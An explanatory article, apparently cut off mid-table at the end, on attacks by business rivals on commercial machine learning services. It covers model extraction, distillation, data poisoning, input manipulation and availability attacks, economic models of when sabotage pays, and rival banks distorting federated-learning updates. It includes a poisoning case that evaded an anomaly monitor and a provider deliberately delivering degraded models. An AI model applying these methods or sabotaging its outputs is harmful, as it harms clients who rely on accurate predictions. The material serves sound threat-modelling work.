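# Attacks by competitors on commercial machine learning services, and the incentives behind them

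## The parties, their rivals and the kinds of attack

A commercial machine learning service is a trained model that a company sells access to, such as a demand forecaster, a fraud detector, a ranking system or a chatbot. The provider is the company that runs and sells the service, and the client is the company that buys it and acts on its outputs. Many clients pay per query and never see the model. They send in data and get back a prediction or text. According to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), such services exist mainly because they spare clients the large datasets, expert staff and computing power that a model of their own would need.

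The arrangement exposes both companies, because the provider lets strangers query one of its most valuable assets and the client bases decisions on a system it cannot inspect. A research field called adversarial machine learning studies attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. They sort attackers by aim, knowledge and access, but do not say who would pay for an attack. Some threat models include business competitors, mostly as thieves. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), for example, attributes model theft to competitors and dataset corruption to insiders. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's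 guide for its own engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) go further and ask readers how they would attack their own sources of training data if they wanted to harm a competitor.

### Two vendors and two retailers

Suppose a software vendor sells demand forecasts to a supermarket chain. The vendor's model learns from the chain's past sales and also uses outside data such as the weather. The chain uses the forecasts to decide how much to order and what to charge. Its shoppers never deal with the vendor, but they notice when shelves are empty. A rival vendor wants the forecasting contract, and a rival retailer wants the chain's shoppers.

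Companies buy such forecasts, and rivals often use the same supplier. Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, uses machine learning to help retailers model demand. ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms* lists Tesco, Morrisons, Sainsbury's and Asda among the company's more than 3,000 customers.

The second vendor is the provider's rival and gains if the first vendor loses its reputation, its customers or its technical lead. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) studied models that ship inside phone apps. They write that if an unethical competitor gets hold of a model, its owner loses the research investment, and with it the competitive edge or the ability to charge more. They say the loss could reach millions of dollars. To the second vendor, the supermarket chain is one account among many. Damage helps the second vendor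 only if customers notice the failure and blame the first vendor, so a forecasting error that nobody notices gains it almost nothing.

The second retailer is a rival of the client chain and gains when the chain stocks and prices badly. It may not know or care whose software caused the mistake. It benefits most from errors that go unnoticed, because a chain that notices bad forecasts will override them or change vendor.

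Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, analyses a nearly identical case. A simulated supermarket forecasts weekend sales of one product and picks the stock level with the highest expected profit. If a unit costs *c*, sells for *p* and brings in only *s* when left over, an extra unit earns *p* − *c* if someone buys it and loses *c* − *s* if nobody does. The shop should keep adding units as long as the chance of selling the next one exceeds (*c* − *s*)/(*p* − *s*). An attacker who makes demand look weaker lowers the estimated chance for every unit, so the shop orders less while still following this rule. With unaltered data the best order was 136 units. With falsified sales figures from the preceding three weeks it was 116, a cut of about 15 per cent (Naveiro describes the goal as 20), and the supermarket's statistical monitor for odd data raised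 no alarm.

That result assumes a very strong attacker who knows the supermarket's model, its costs and all its data, and can alter its records. Naveiro suggests that this attacker could be an insider. A rival retailer would seldom have that much knowledge and access.

The direction of the error matters to the second retailer too. If the chain understocks, shoppers go elsewhere, but if it overstocks, it may cut its prices to clear the shelves, which doesn't help a competing shop. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in factories that schedule energy-hungry production around forecast power prices. Manipulated forecasts could erode the profits from this scheduling, and the damage depended more on the direction of the manipulation than on its size.

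### When the provider joins the client's rival

The vendor itself may be dishonest. Qolomany, Mohammed and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection*, consider cloud providers that collect data from small connected devices, train prediction models on it and send the models back to run on the devices. Their two test cases are predicting the remaining life of turbofan engines and predicting the flow of city traffic. The attacker in their threat model is a provider that deliberately delivers a model with poor or wrong results to profit by colluding with its clients' competitors. In the supermarket example, the second retailer would pay the first vendor to give the chain slightly worse forecasts.

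Collusion of this kind would remove the obstacle in Naveiro's scenario, since the vendor already has the model and the data. But the vendor would risk losing this client, and perhaps all its others, if the arrangement were discovered. Qolomany and colleagues do not work out whether the bribe could be large enough to justify that risk. They state the incentive in a single sentence, as an assumption, and cite no case of it. Their remedy favours the models that agree most with the rest of a pool built by different providers, so it helps only a client that can use several providers. Other researchers also suspect providers, though not of this particular motive. Marshall and colleagues list a malicious provider who plants a hidden bypass in a client's model, and *Atlas* (2025), a scheme for tracing where models come from, treats providers as possible attackers and the users of models as trustworthy.

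The two outside rivals could also work together. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe one attacker who queries a model many times in search of an input that fools it, and usually throws the other answers away. A second attacker could use those answers to copy the model. The two can split the cost of the queries, or one can sell the results to the other. Duddu and colleagues tested five new pairings of attacks to see whether one attack would strengthen the other. These tests concern technical fit and don't show whether companies make such deals.

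### Four kinds of attack

*Extraction* means building a copy of a model, or of part of it, from its answers to queries. The copier sends in its own data, records the answers and trains a new model on the pairs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) traces the exposure to the public interface that makes the service usable. Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side*, tried extraction on a model that predicts where the wiring of a computer chip will be congested. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the original scored 0.806. A competitor with a quarter as much labelled data scored 0.765 when it trained on that data alone, 0.796 when it trained only on the original's answers, and 0.811 when it used both. The competitor saves mostly on labels, because producing a thousand of them for large chip designs would keep dozens of machines busy for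 months. Extraction is mainly useful to a rival of the provider. The second retailer could simply buy a subscription, and would want a copy mainly to test which false data would mislead the real forecaster. Vassilev and colleagues observe that extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

*Poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a model learns or which it looks up. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) separates poisoning that ruins predictions generally from poisoning that changes only a few chosen predictions. The second vendor would want the broad kind, ideally in data that serves many clients at once. The second retailer would want the narrow kind, confined to the chain's fresh food, for example, so that the other predictions stay accurate enough to keep the chain's trust. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the forecasting literature, includes retail among the fields vulnerable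 to falsified data. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning hard to mount in practice, and the real cases they describe involve systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them, such as an early chatbot and an email spam filter. A demand forecaster also keeps learning, but from sales, so an outsider would have to break into the sales records or pay for purchases. Marshall and colleagues nonetheless called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, partly because no standard way of detecting it existed in 2019. Outsiders can more easily poison chatbots that look up documents before answering, but according to *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), methods that work well alone often do much worse when several attackers compete over the same answers.

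*Input manipulation* means feeding a deployed model material designed to produce a wrong or favourable output, without changing the model. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains that an attacker would target the weather data used to forecast electricity demand, because the operator guards the trained model well but gets weather forecasts from outside services. Input manipulation is harder to distinguish from poisoning in forecasting, because models both learn from recent history and use it to make forecasts. In a borderline example from Naveiro, an advertiser must pay 100 for a slot that earns 0.95 per viewer, so it needs about 105 visitors to break even. Without interference, the forecast is around 80, but a modest number of fake visits pushes it over the threshold, so buying the slot appears to be the best decision even though it would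 lose money. Input manipulation suits the client's rival, which can target one decision by one company and leave the model unchanged. It is more useful to the provider's rival when the output is public, because a bad stockroom forecast attracts no publicity. If someone provokes a chatbot into an embarrassing answer, its provider's reputation suffers somewhat, and Marshall and colleagues tell engineers to plan for that.

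*Availability attacks* overload a service so that it becomes slow, costly or unreachable. Some rely on the volume of queries. Others use inputs that take the model unusually long to process, and Vassilev and colleagues note that these require only the ability to send queries. *FRAME* (2025), a method for scoring such risks, gives the example of a system that responds more slowly across all operations. This is close to ideal for the second vendor, because every client sees the failure at once and knows whose service it is. It is less useful to the second retailer, which may well buy from the same vendor and be affected too, and the chain will at least know to order by hand.

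An outage at a shared supplier can affect its customers unevenly. After ransomware hit Blue Yonder in November 2024, Morrisons warned its wholesale and convenience customers that availability on some lines might drop as low as 60 per cent, according to BeyondMachines' *Supply chain software provider Blue Yonder reports ransomware attack*. Sainsbury's had its service back within days, and Walgreens and Gap reported no effect, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. Such an outage could therefore move shoppers from one retailer to another, but an attacker would have trouble choosing which retailers gained or lost them.

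### Copying and sabotage

Sabotage is a deliberate, costly act that lowers a competitor's performance, whereas copying raises the copier's own. Unlike a saboteur, who needs the service to fail, a copier needs it to keep working, and the copy is worth more the better the service works. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports an example in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). While the Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting Claude's answers to train its own model, Anthropic released a new version of Claude, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to it.

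Xie and colleagues point out that copying a model by extraction leaves the original service working but threatens the provider's competitive advantage and business value. Evidence that companies copy one another's models does not show that they also sabotage them. A company would rarely do both to the same service at once, because degraded answers make poor training data. But it could copy the model first and sabotage the service later. Sun and colleagues warn that a leaked model makes it easier to find inputs that defeat the original.

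People who build these systems seem to find copying a more believable motive than others. One practitioner in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) feared that theft would let competitors match the company's results "with minimum efforts". Some participants dismissed a threat because they could not imagine anyone motivated enough to attempt it.

### Lawful rivals, criminals and states

Plenty of lawful conduct harms a competitor. If the second vendor publishes an honest comparison in which its forecasts perform better, the first vendor may lose as many customers as it would to an attack. Lawful testing can also resemble extraction in the provider's logs. According to an article reposted on longform.social, prospective buyers may also want large samples of a model's answers to judge its reliability before they pay.

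Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic describes it as a widely used and legitimate method, which leading developers routinely apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes unauthorised when the provider's terms forbid it. Because the provider writes those terms, "unauthorised" means that distillation breaks the provider's rules, which does not by itself settle how a court would rule.

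Criminals can cause the same damage for other reasons. The Blue Yonder attack hit private cloud services that support demand forecasting and automated ordering, according to RH-ISAC's *Blue Yonder Software Hack Impacting UK Grocery and FMCG Stores*. To a supermarket, it would have looked just like sabotage by a competitor. But a ransomware group called Termite claimed responsibility, according to ThaiCERT's *A new ransomware group, “Termite,” has attacked Blue Yonder, impacting Starbucks* (2024). Such a group wants a ransom and earns nothing when shoppers change stores. A criminal could still sell stolen access or data to a rival, and Duddu and colleagues draw their comparison from cyber-crime markets where that kind of trade already happens.

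States are harder to separate from companies. In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) stated that the company had seen frequent extraction by private companies around the world, which it called a type of corporate espionage. It had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled hacking teams often backed by governments. Anthropic puts more weight on governments. It argues that foreign developers can pass copied capabilities on to armies and intelligence services, and that copying undermines US export controls on advanced chips, a policy Anthropic openly supports. Both descriptions can fit the same conduct, because a developer that copies a model in order to sell its own is the provider's rival even if its government also benefits.

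## The economic theory of when an attack on a rival pays

Two vendors bidding for the same supermarket chain are in what economists call a contest. Each spends money that it can't get back, and the one that performs better wins a prize. Patent races, lawsuits, elections and promotions have the same structure. A contestant can improve its chances by sabotaging its rival or by improving its own performance, which economists call effort. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys economic models of this choice. One of its business examples is John H. Patterson, owner of the National Cash Register Company, who in the 1890s employed salesmen who did not have to sell anything. They followed rival salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed, which kept the market open for Patterson's machines.

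### The contest model

In the basic model, a contestant gets a prize worth *w*₁ if it wins and a smaller one worth *w*₂ if it loses. The difference, Δ*w*, is the prize spread. If the contestant puts in effort *e* and sabotage *s*, wins with probability *p* and bears a total cost *c*, its expected payoff π is

π = *w*₂ + *p*(*e*, *s*) × Δ*w* − *c*(*e*, *s*)

A contestant always receives the losing prize, and with probability *p* also receives the spread between the winning and losing prizes. That probability depends on the rivals' actions as well as the contestant's own. Chowdhury and Gürtler's cost of sabotage includes the expense of the attack itself, the expense of hiding it, and the punishment if someone detects it.

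To find the best amount of sabotage, hold effort fixed and consider one more unit of sabotage. It raises the chance of winning by ∂*p*/∂*s*, which is worth that amount times the prize spread, and it raises the cost by ∂*c*/∂*s*. The losing prize stays the same and drops out. The contestant should carry on as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so it stops where

(∂*p*/∂*s*) × Δ*w* = ∂*c*/∂*s*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the spread between winning and losing is $3m, and that a vendor's first $10,000 of sabotage raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. This raises its expected earnings by $30,000. If a second $10,000 adds half a point, it brings in $15,000 and is still worth spending. If a third adds a fifth of a point, it brings in only $6,000, so the vendor earns most by stopping at $20,000.

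The marginal condition applies only to contestants that commit some sabotage. If even the first unit of sabotage does a contestant more harm than good, the best amount is zero. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) warns that an analysis based on this condition may mislead when contestants differ greatly in ability, because some may then do best with no sabotage. Legal risk causes a similar problem. A company that attacks a rival once is already exposed to most of the penalty, so it has to compare a whole attack with no attack.

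The gap between the winner's and loser's prizes rewards both effort and sabotage, so a contestant will favour whichever adds more to its chance of winning per dollar. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, models two identical contestants for whom effort and sabotage cost the same. Each one's output is its own effort, minus the other's sabotage, plus luck. In equilibrium, each spends as much on the two together as it would have spent on effort alone if sabotage were impossible. Every dollar spent on sabotage is therefore taken from effort, and since both sides do equal damage, each still wins half the time. Two such vendors would give the chain worse forecasts without either gaining an advantage over the other.

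### Prize spread

The standard result on prize spread comes from a study of pay. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) showed that when rewards depend on how workers compare with one another, compressing salaries reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. A smaller Δ*w* makes each added point of winning probability worth less. If each further unit of sabotage costs more than the one before, the contestant cuts back until the marginal cost of sabotage again equals its marginal benefit. Honest effort falls for the same reason, so Lazear recommends some compression rather than equal pay for everyone.

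For a vendor, the spread is the margin on a contract minus what it would earn without the contract. A chain that gives all its forecasting to one vendor for several years creates a large spread. If the chain instead splits a $3m margin 60 to 40 between the two best bidders, the best earns $1.8m and the second-best $1.2m, so the spread falls to $0.6m.

Economists disagree about how sabotage grows with the prize. In a two-stage model that Amegashie describes, contestants do not sabotage below a certain prize. Above it, their productive effort stops growing and only their sabotage increases. If that model is right, very large contracts would be much more dangerous than medium-sized ones. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a model in which sabotage doesn't depend on the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, but only under very restrictive assumptions about production and costs. Laboratory experiments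 mostly support Lazear's prediction that sabotage rises with that gap.

The size of the prize matters most in a close race. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) models two firms competing for a single prize, which goes entirely to the one with the better solution. Each firm decides whether to work in-house or open its project to outside contributors. If a firm opens its project, its competitor can see its progress and then decide whether to attack. An attack is worth the whole prize if it moves the attacker from second place to first, and nothing otherwise. A chain that tests two forecasters for a month and hires the more accurate one creates much the same contest. If the test scores are public, a vendor that is slightly behind can see how little damage it would need to do to win.

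### Choosing a target

With three or more contestants, a saboteur also has to choose whom to attack, a question that Lazear's model omits and Münster addresses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor has a 30 per cent chance of beating a strong rival and an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one, and must beat both to win the contract. If the two results are independent, it wins 24 per cent of the time. An attack that improves its chance against the strong rival by 10 points raises this to 32 per cent (0.4 × 0.8). The same improvement against the weak rival raises it only to 27 per cent (0.3 × 0.9), because the vendor would probably still lose to the strong one.

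Münster proves a general version, in which, of any two contestants, the one with the higher expected output suffers at least as much sabotage from each of the others. The proof requires that the damage from different attackers adds up, and it restricts the form luck can take. In the simplest case, where damage rises in proportion to sabotage and only the total sabotage affects its cost, every contestant has the same chance of winning, whatever their ability. That holds only if every contestant puts in some effort and sabotages every rival. The ablest may then prefer not to compete, and a buyer could end up choosing among mediocre bidders.

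The leader isn't always the target. Münster considers "easy victims", who attract more sabotage because they are easier to damage. A vendor whose model learns from public web data might be one, even if its forecasts were only average. In another model, which Münster contrasts with his own, the harm one attacker does depends on how much the others are already doing, and the strongest contestant does not necessarily suffer most. A leader too far ahead to catch is also safe, because sabotage could not change the result.

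The format of the contest also affects which rivals a player has reason to attack. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, players in a contest with several rounds may gang up on weak rivals early to eliminate them. In an elimination contest with two semifinals, the strongest player may help the weaker player in the other semifinal to get an easier opponent in the final. A vendor on a shortlist could have a similar reason to damage one competitor and leave a less dangerous one alone. If every contestant except the last receives a prize, contestants have reason to attack the weakest, since they only need to avoid finishing last. A buyer that keeps several suppliers and drops the worst one each year would create this incentive.

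When teams compete, the best target may be the opposing team's weakest member. Amegashie explains that this happens when each member's work makes the others' more valuable and extra work by any one member brings diminishing returns. The parts of a forecasting service resemble a team in that the data feed, model and servers are of little use without one another. By the same logic, an attacker would look for the weakest part and might not attack the model at all.

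### Free riding

A vendor that sabotages a rival also helps the rival's other competitors, while the gains from improving its own forecasts go to it alone. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), a study of lobbying, concludes that this makes sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. The saboteur bears all the expense and legal risk while the other competitors share the benefit for free, so each would rather someone else did it. As the number of competitors grows, the saboteur's share of the benefit shrinks, but honest effort still improves its position against all of them.

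The diversion ratio is the proportion of a victim's lost sales that goes to the attacker. If the victim's former customers spread evenly over two remaining vendors, including the attacker, the ratio is one half. With four remaining vendors, it is one quarter.

Free riding is less of an obstacle when a single attack hits every competitor except the attacker. For example, a vendor with its own weather data might gain from corrupting a public weather feed that all its rivals rely on. In a laboratory experiment that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, each act of sabotage reduced the output of all opponents, and the number of contestants did not affect the amount of sabotage.

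Some of the lost sales may go to no competitor, since a chain that has suffered from bad forecasts may go back to ordering by hand or build its own system. An even split among the remaining vendors is therefore an optimistic estimate of the attacker's gain. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that every model of sabotage they know of fixes the overall probability that someone wins the prize, although it can vary in some real contests.

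### Raising rivals' costs

An attacker can also profit without taking a contract from anyone. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare two ways for a dominant firm to harm smaller competitors. In predatory pricing, it sells cheaply until they leave the market. It loses money faster than they do, and the later profits that would make up for this are speculative. If it raises their costs instead, they soon cut their output, and it can raise its price or sell more straight away, even if they stay in the market. Salop and Scheffman add in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987) that the attacker does not necessarily need market power in the classical sense.

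*Exclusion and Antitrust* gives a classic example of raising rivals' costs: the American aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its rivals. Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities. An availability attack could similarly raise a machine learning provider's costs, because the provider pays for the computing power each answer uses.

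The strategy pays if, at the attacker's original level of sales, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the smaller firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, rises by ΔMC. In Salop and Scheffman's model the price then rises by

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × ε*ₛ*)]

Here ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, ε*ₛ* measures how readily the smaller firms expand in response, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. With invented values of 0.5 for ε, 2 for ε*ₛ* and 60 per cent for σ, an attack that adds $1 to the smaller firms' marginal cost raises the price by about 62 cents. The attack then pays even if it adds 50 cents to the attacker's own average cost. If customers are much more sensitive to price, with ε at 4, the price rises by only about 17 cents, and an attack with the same 50-cent cost loses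 money.

This theory covers only part of what an attack on a machine learning service might cost the victim. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, which change with output. A provider that hires a security team or rebuilds its data checks takes on a fixed cost, which it pays however many queries it answers. A fixed cost gives the victim no direct reason to raise its price, so the attacker may gain nothing at first. The attacker gains if the extra cost makes a small competitor close or keeps a new one from entering.

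### A worked example for the provider's rival

The usual way of counting punishment as a cost comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. If they care only about average outcomes, they count punishment as the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of being caught and punished.

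The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor has a forecasting contract with a margin of $3m. An attack by a rival adds 20 percentage points to the vendor's chance of losing the contract, so the vendor's expected loss is $600,000. The attack costs the rival $20,000 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a $5m penalty. The rival would earn the same margin on the contract, but might not win it.

| | Rival captures half | Rival captures a quarter |
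|---|---|---|
| Rival's share of the $600,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of the attack | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Expected penalty | −$250,000 | −$250,000 |
| Net payoff | +$30,000 | −$120,000 |

The rival breaks even if it captures 45 per cent of the lost business. If two evenly matched competitors remain, including the attacker, each captures half and the attack is just profitable. If three remain, each captures a third and the attacker loses money. This illustrates Konrad's point that an attack is less profitable when more competitors share the gains.

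The cost of the attack matters little in this example. Even if the attack were free, the rival that captures a quarter would lose $100,000, so cheaper tools would change little unless they also made the attack more damaging or harder to trace. The chance of punishment matters much more. If it rose from 5 per cent to 6, even the rival that captures half would lose money. If it fell to 2 per cent, the rival that captures only a quarter would make $30,000.

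The 20-point increase is probably the most doubtful number, because an attacker can't be sure in advance that the customer will notice the failure, blame the vendor and be free to leave. If the attack adds only 17 points, the rival that captures half loses money.

### A worked example for the client's rival

A rival retailer gains less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that corrupted forecasts leave the supermarket chain short of stock and cost it $400,000 in sales. If the rival retailer's diversion ratio is 30 per cent, it sells an extra $120,000 of goods. At a margin of 25 per cent, it earns $30,000 before paying for the attack.

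The same $20,000 attack would leave the retailer $10,000. A 0.2 per cent chance, or one in 500, of a $5m penalty would cancel that gain. The retailer would cover the full $270,000 of costs in the vendor's example only if the chain lost $3.6m in sales, nine times as much.

The rival vendor stands to gain much more than the rival retailer because it has a chance of winning a whole contract, while the retailer picks up a fraction of many small purchases and earns a thin margin on each. The retailer also needs enough stock to serve the extra shoppers. It might gain more if it could raise its prices while the chain's shelves were empty, or if it operated in a town with only two supermarkets, where its diversion ratio could be far above 30 per cent. It might also gain more if nobody noticed the bad forecasts for months, but a longer attack gives the chain and its vendor more time to find the cause.

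### What changes the result

Splitting the contract greatly reduces the payoff from an attack. With the 60 to 40 split described earlier, the prize spread is $0.6m, and 20 points of it are worth $120,000. A rival vendor that captured half of that would gain $60,000 before costs and lose $210,000 after them. However, both vendors would also have less reason to improve their forecasts, which would hurt the chain.

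Market concentration increases the attacker's gain by raising the diversion ratio. It may also make the attacker easier to identify, since a victim with one serious competitor has an obvious suspect. This could offset part of the gain, but the contest models do not include it.

Switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing supplier, can either reduce or increase the attacker's profit. If a chain has built its ordering system around one vendor's software, a bad month may not be enough to make it leave, and the 20 points shrink. But once a customer has left, the same costs keep it from coming back, so the attacker profits for longer.

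Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2015), in *When Bitcoin Mining Pools Run Dry*, put the lasting effect into a formal model. A mining pool is a service that combines many people's computers to earn new bitcoins and divides the proceeds, and pools compete for members. In the model, two pools decide in each round how strongly to attack each other. An attack reduces the victim's revenue for that round and also prompts the affected members to reconsider where they belong. Some other members, a share *M*, reconsider in every round anyway. Those who reconsider spread out over all the pools according to how attractive each one is. Neither pool has a reason to attack if

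*C* ≥ (*A*₁ × *A*₂) ÷ min(*M*, 1 − *A*₁, 1 − *A*₂)

*C* is the cost of a full-strength attack as a share of all pools' combined revenue, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the shares of moving members that the larger and smaller pools attract. Suppose that *A*₁ is 40 per cent and *A*₂ is 20 per cent. If half the members reconsider in every round, neither pool attacks as long as *C* is at least 16 per cent. If only a tenth reconsider, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, because members who rarely move are slow to return after an attack drives them away. With *C* at 16 per cent, the larger pool would then do best to attack a peaceful rival at about 18 per cent of full strength.

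The formula also fits the small-number result. Two pools that each attract 5 per cent of moving members have little to gain from attacking each other, and when half the members reconsider, even an attack that costs 0.5 per cent of total revenue is too expensive. The model is less suited to business software because it assumes that every member affected by an attack is free to reconsider at once, and a customer under contract, such as a supermarket chain, usually isn't.

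Vasek, Thornton and Moore (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, used forum posts to document 142 overload attacks on 40 Bitcoin services between May 2011 and October 2013. Laszka and colleagues cite it as finding that about 29 per cent of known mining pools had been attacked at least once, as had 63 per cent of pools with more than 5 per cent of the network's computing power. That fits the theory that contestants target leaders, but a large pool is also a better target for extortion. According to *A New Game-Theoretic Analysis of DDoS Attacks Against Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019), no mining pool had claimed responsibility for an attack on another, so the figures can't show how many attacks came from competitors.

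An attack is less attractive to a rival that uses the same supplier as the target. If the rival retailer in the example buys forecasts from the same vendor and loses $120,000 of its own sales, that loss cancels its gain from the chain's troubles. However, Salop and Scheffman show that a shared cost increase can leave the whole industry better off, including the attacker, if entry barriers keep new firms out, customers have few alternatives and marginal costs rise by more than average costs, because prices can then rise by enough to outweigh the added costs. Retailers that all had trouble with the same forecaster could benefit this way only if shoppers had nowhere else to shop.

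An attack may also damage trust in the whole industry. Laszka and colleagues note that Bitcoin businesses compete with one another but all depend on public trust in the currency. Vendors of machine learning services have a similar common interest. Suppose the rival vendor in the first example already earns $10m a year from other customers. If news of the failure makes clients warier of all such forecasts and the vendor loses 1 per cent of that, or $100,000, its gain of $30,000 becomes a net loss of $70,000. A large, established vendor has more to lose in this way than a newcomer with few customers.

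The victim may also retaliate. If it can expose a similar $3m contract of the attacker's to the same 20-point risk, retaliation would cost the attacker $600,000 on average, so even a 5 per cent chance of it cancels the $30,000 gain. The victim has to work out who attacked it, but it needs less proof than a court would. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage in laboratory experiments, but also that destruction can spiral when each act of retaliation provokes another. A victim that guesses wrong could start such a spiral with an innocent company.

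### Risk and divided firms

These calculations assume that a firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. Few companies would treat a 5 per cent chance of losing $5m as equivalent to a certain loss of $250,000. Consider a company worth $10m whose owners value money on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. The attack that nets $30,000 on average gives them a 10 per cent chance of gaining an extra $3m and a 5 per cent chance of losing $5m. They would find it about as bad as a certain loss of $94,000, and so would not attack.

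Dickson et al. show that cautious contestants, for whom each extra dollar matters less than the one before, spend relatively little to win a large prize. Such contestants would be less tempted by a very large contract than the basic model implies.

A company close to failure may reach the opposite conclusion. If it has only $1m, that is the most it can lose, even if the penalty is $5m. Its expected penalty is therefore $50,000 instead of $250,000. The attack would bring it $230,000 if it captured half the lost business and $80,000 if it captured a quarter. A shell company set up for the attack would have even less to lose, if nobody could trace it to its owners.

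Becker shows that increasing the punishment by a given percentage deters risk-averse offenders more than increasing the chance of conviction by the same percentage, and that the opposite is true of offenders who like risk. Studies of serious crimes in the United States, such as robbery and burglary, usually found that the chance of conviction mattered more, which Becker takes as a sign that those offenders liked risk. The finding may not apply to companies with lawyers and shareholders.

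The other doubtful assumption is that a firm acts like one person. Suppose that a sales manager would get a $50,000 bonus for winning the contract. In the case where the rival captures a quarter of the lost business, the attack raises the manager's chance of that bonus by 5 points, which is worth $2,500. The company pays for the attack and any fine, so with a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the manager gains on average unless being caught would be worse for them than losing $50,000. The company expects to lose $120,000. Many managers would lose far more than $50,000 if they were dismissed or prosecuted, and they would refuse even an attack that was profitable for the company. An attack that needs several people is harder still, because any of them could report it.

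Promotion may also favour people who are willing to take part in an attack. Amegashie cites Lazear's argument that when promotion depends heavily on winning, aggressive people, whom Lazear calls hawks, will come to dominate the upper ranks. A board of hawks might approve an attack that the average employee would reject.

Rivalry between employees can also harm their own company's products. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a Microsoft engineer who said that colleagues openly sabotaged one another's work under a review system that ranked employees against each other. *Sabotaging Teammates and Rent Dissipation in a Rent-Seeking Contest* (Shinohara, 2023) models teams that compete for a prize while their members can sabotage one another. In the model, the share of the prize that teams use up competing always grows with the number of teams, but can rise or fall as teams get larger. A vendor whose forecasts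 suddenly get worse may therefore have to consider sabotage by its own staff.

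## Models of competitors who train a shared system

A company can sometimes attack a rival's system from inside, because competitors sometimes train one model together, with each supplying part of the data the others learn from. Banks have a good reason to do this to detect fraud. A criminal who tries the same trick on five banks may leave too few cases in each bank's records for any one bank to learn the pattern, while the five together might have enough. Each bank is then a client of a shared system that its rivals are allowed to send data to.

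Banks may be unwilling or legally unable to share customers' records, but federated learning lets them train a model together without doing so. *FedCompetitors* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. A central server sends the current model to every bank. Each bank trains it further on its own data and sends back an update, the resulting changes to the model's settings. The server combines the updates into a new model and repeats the process until the model stops improving. The raw records never leave the bank, which protects customers but also makes it hard for anyone else to check that an update is genuine.

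### A game between competitors

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, ask what such members would do if each wanted an accurate model and also wanted its competitors' models to be worse. They give each firm this reward:

reward = average error of the other firms − λ × the firm's own error

Error here is the average squared distance between a firm's final estimate and the truth. The number λ measures how much the firm cares about its own accuracy. A firm with a λ of 3 values a one-point cut in its own error as much as a three-point rise in everyone else's.

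In the simplest version, the firms want to estimate a single average, such as the typical loss from a new kind of card fraud. Each firm works out the average in its own records and reports it to the server, which averages the reports and sends the result back. A firm can distort its report by adding random noise or a bias. It can also decide how much to rely on the pooled average, and may combine it with its own.

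A firm that distorts its report loses no accuracy, because it knows what it added and can subtract it from the pooled figure. It therefore gains from distortion at any value of λ, as long as its competitors give the pooled figure some weight. Even a firm that cares a hundred times more about its own accuracy than about its competitors' errors gains a little from misleading them.

Moderate noise is also easy to excuse. Dorner and colleagues point out that noise up to a certain level has the same effect as leaving out a random part of the firm's data. Firms may also add noise to protect their customers' privacy.

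### A two-bank example

Suppose two banks each have a λ of 3 and, working alone, an error of 100, or a typical miss of about $10. If both report honestly, averaging their figures halves the error to 50.

Bank A now adds noise with a variance of 300 to its report. The server averages A's report with B's, which halves the noise and so quarters its variance. B's error therefore rises from 50 to 125, which is higher than if B had used only its own figure. If B suspects this, its best response is to give the pooled figure a weight of 40 per cent and its own figure 60 per cent, which lowers its error to 80.

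| | A's error | B's error | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
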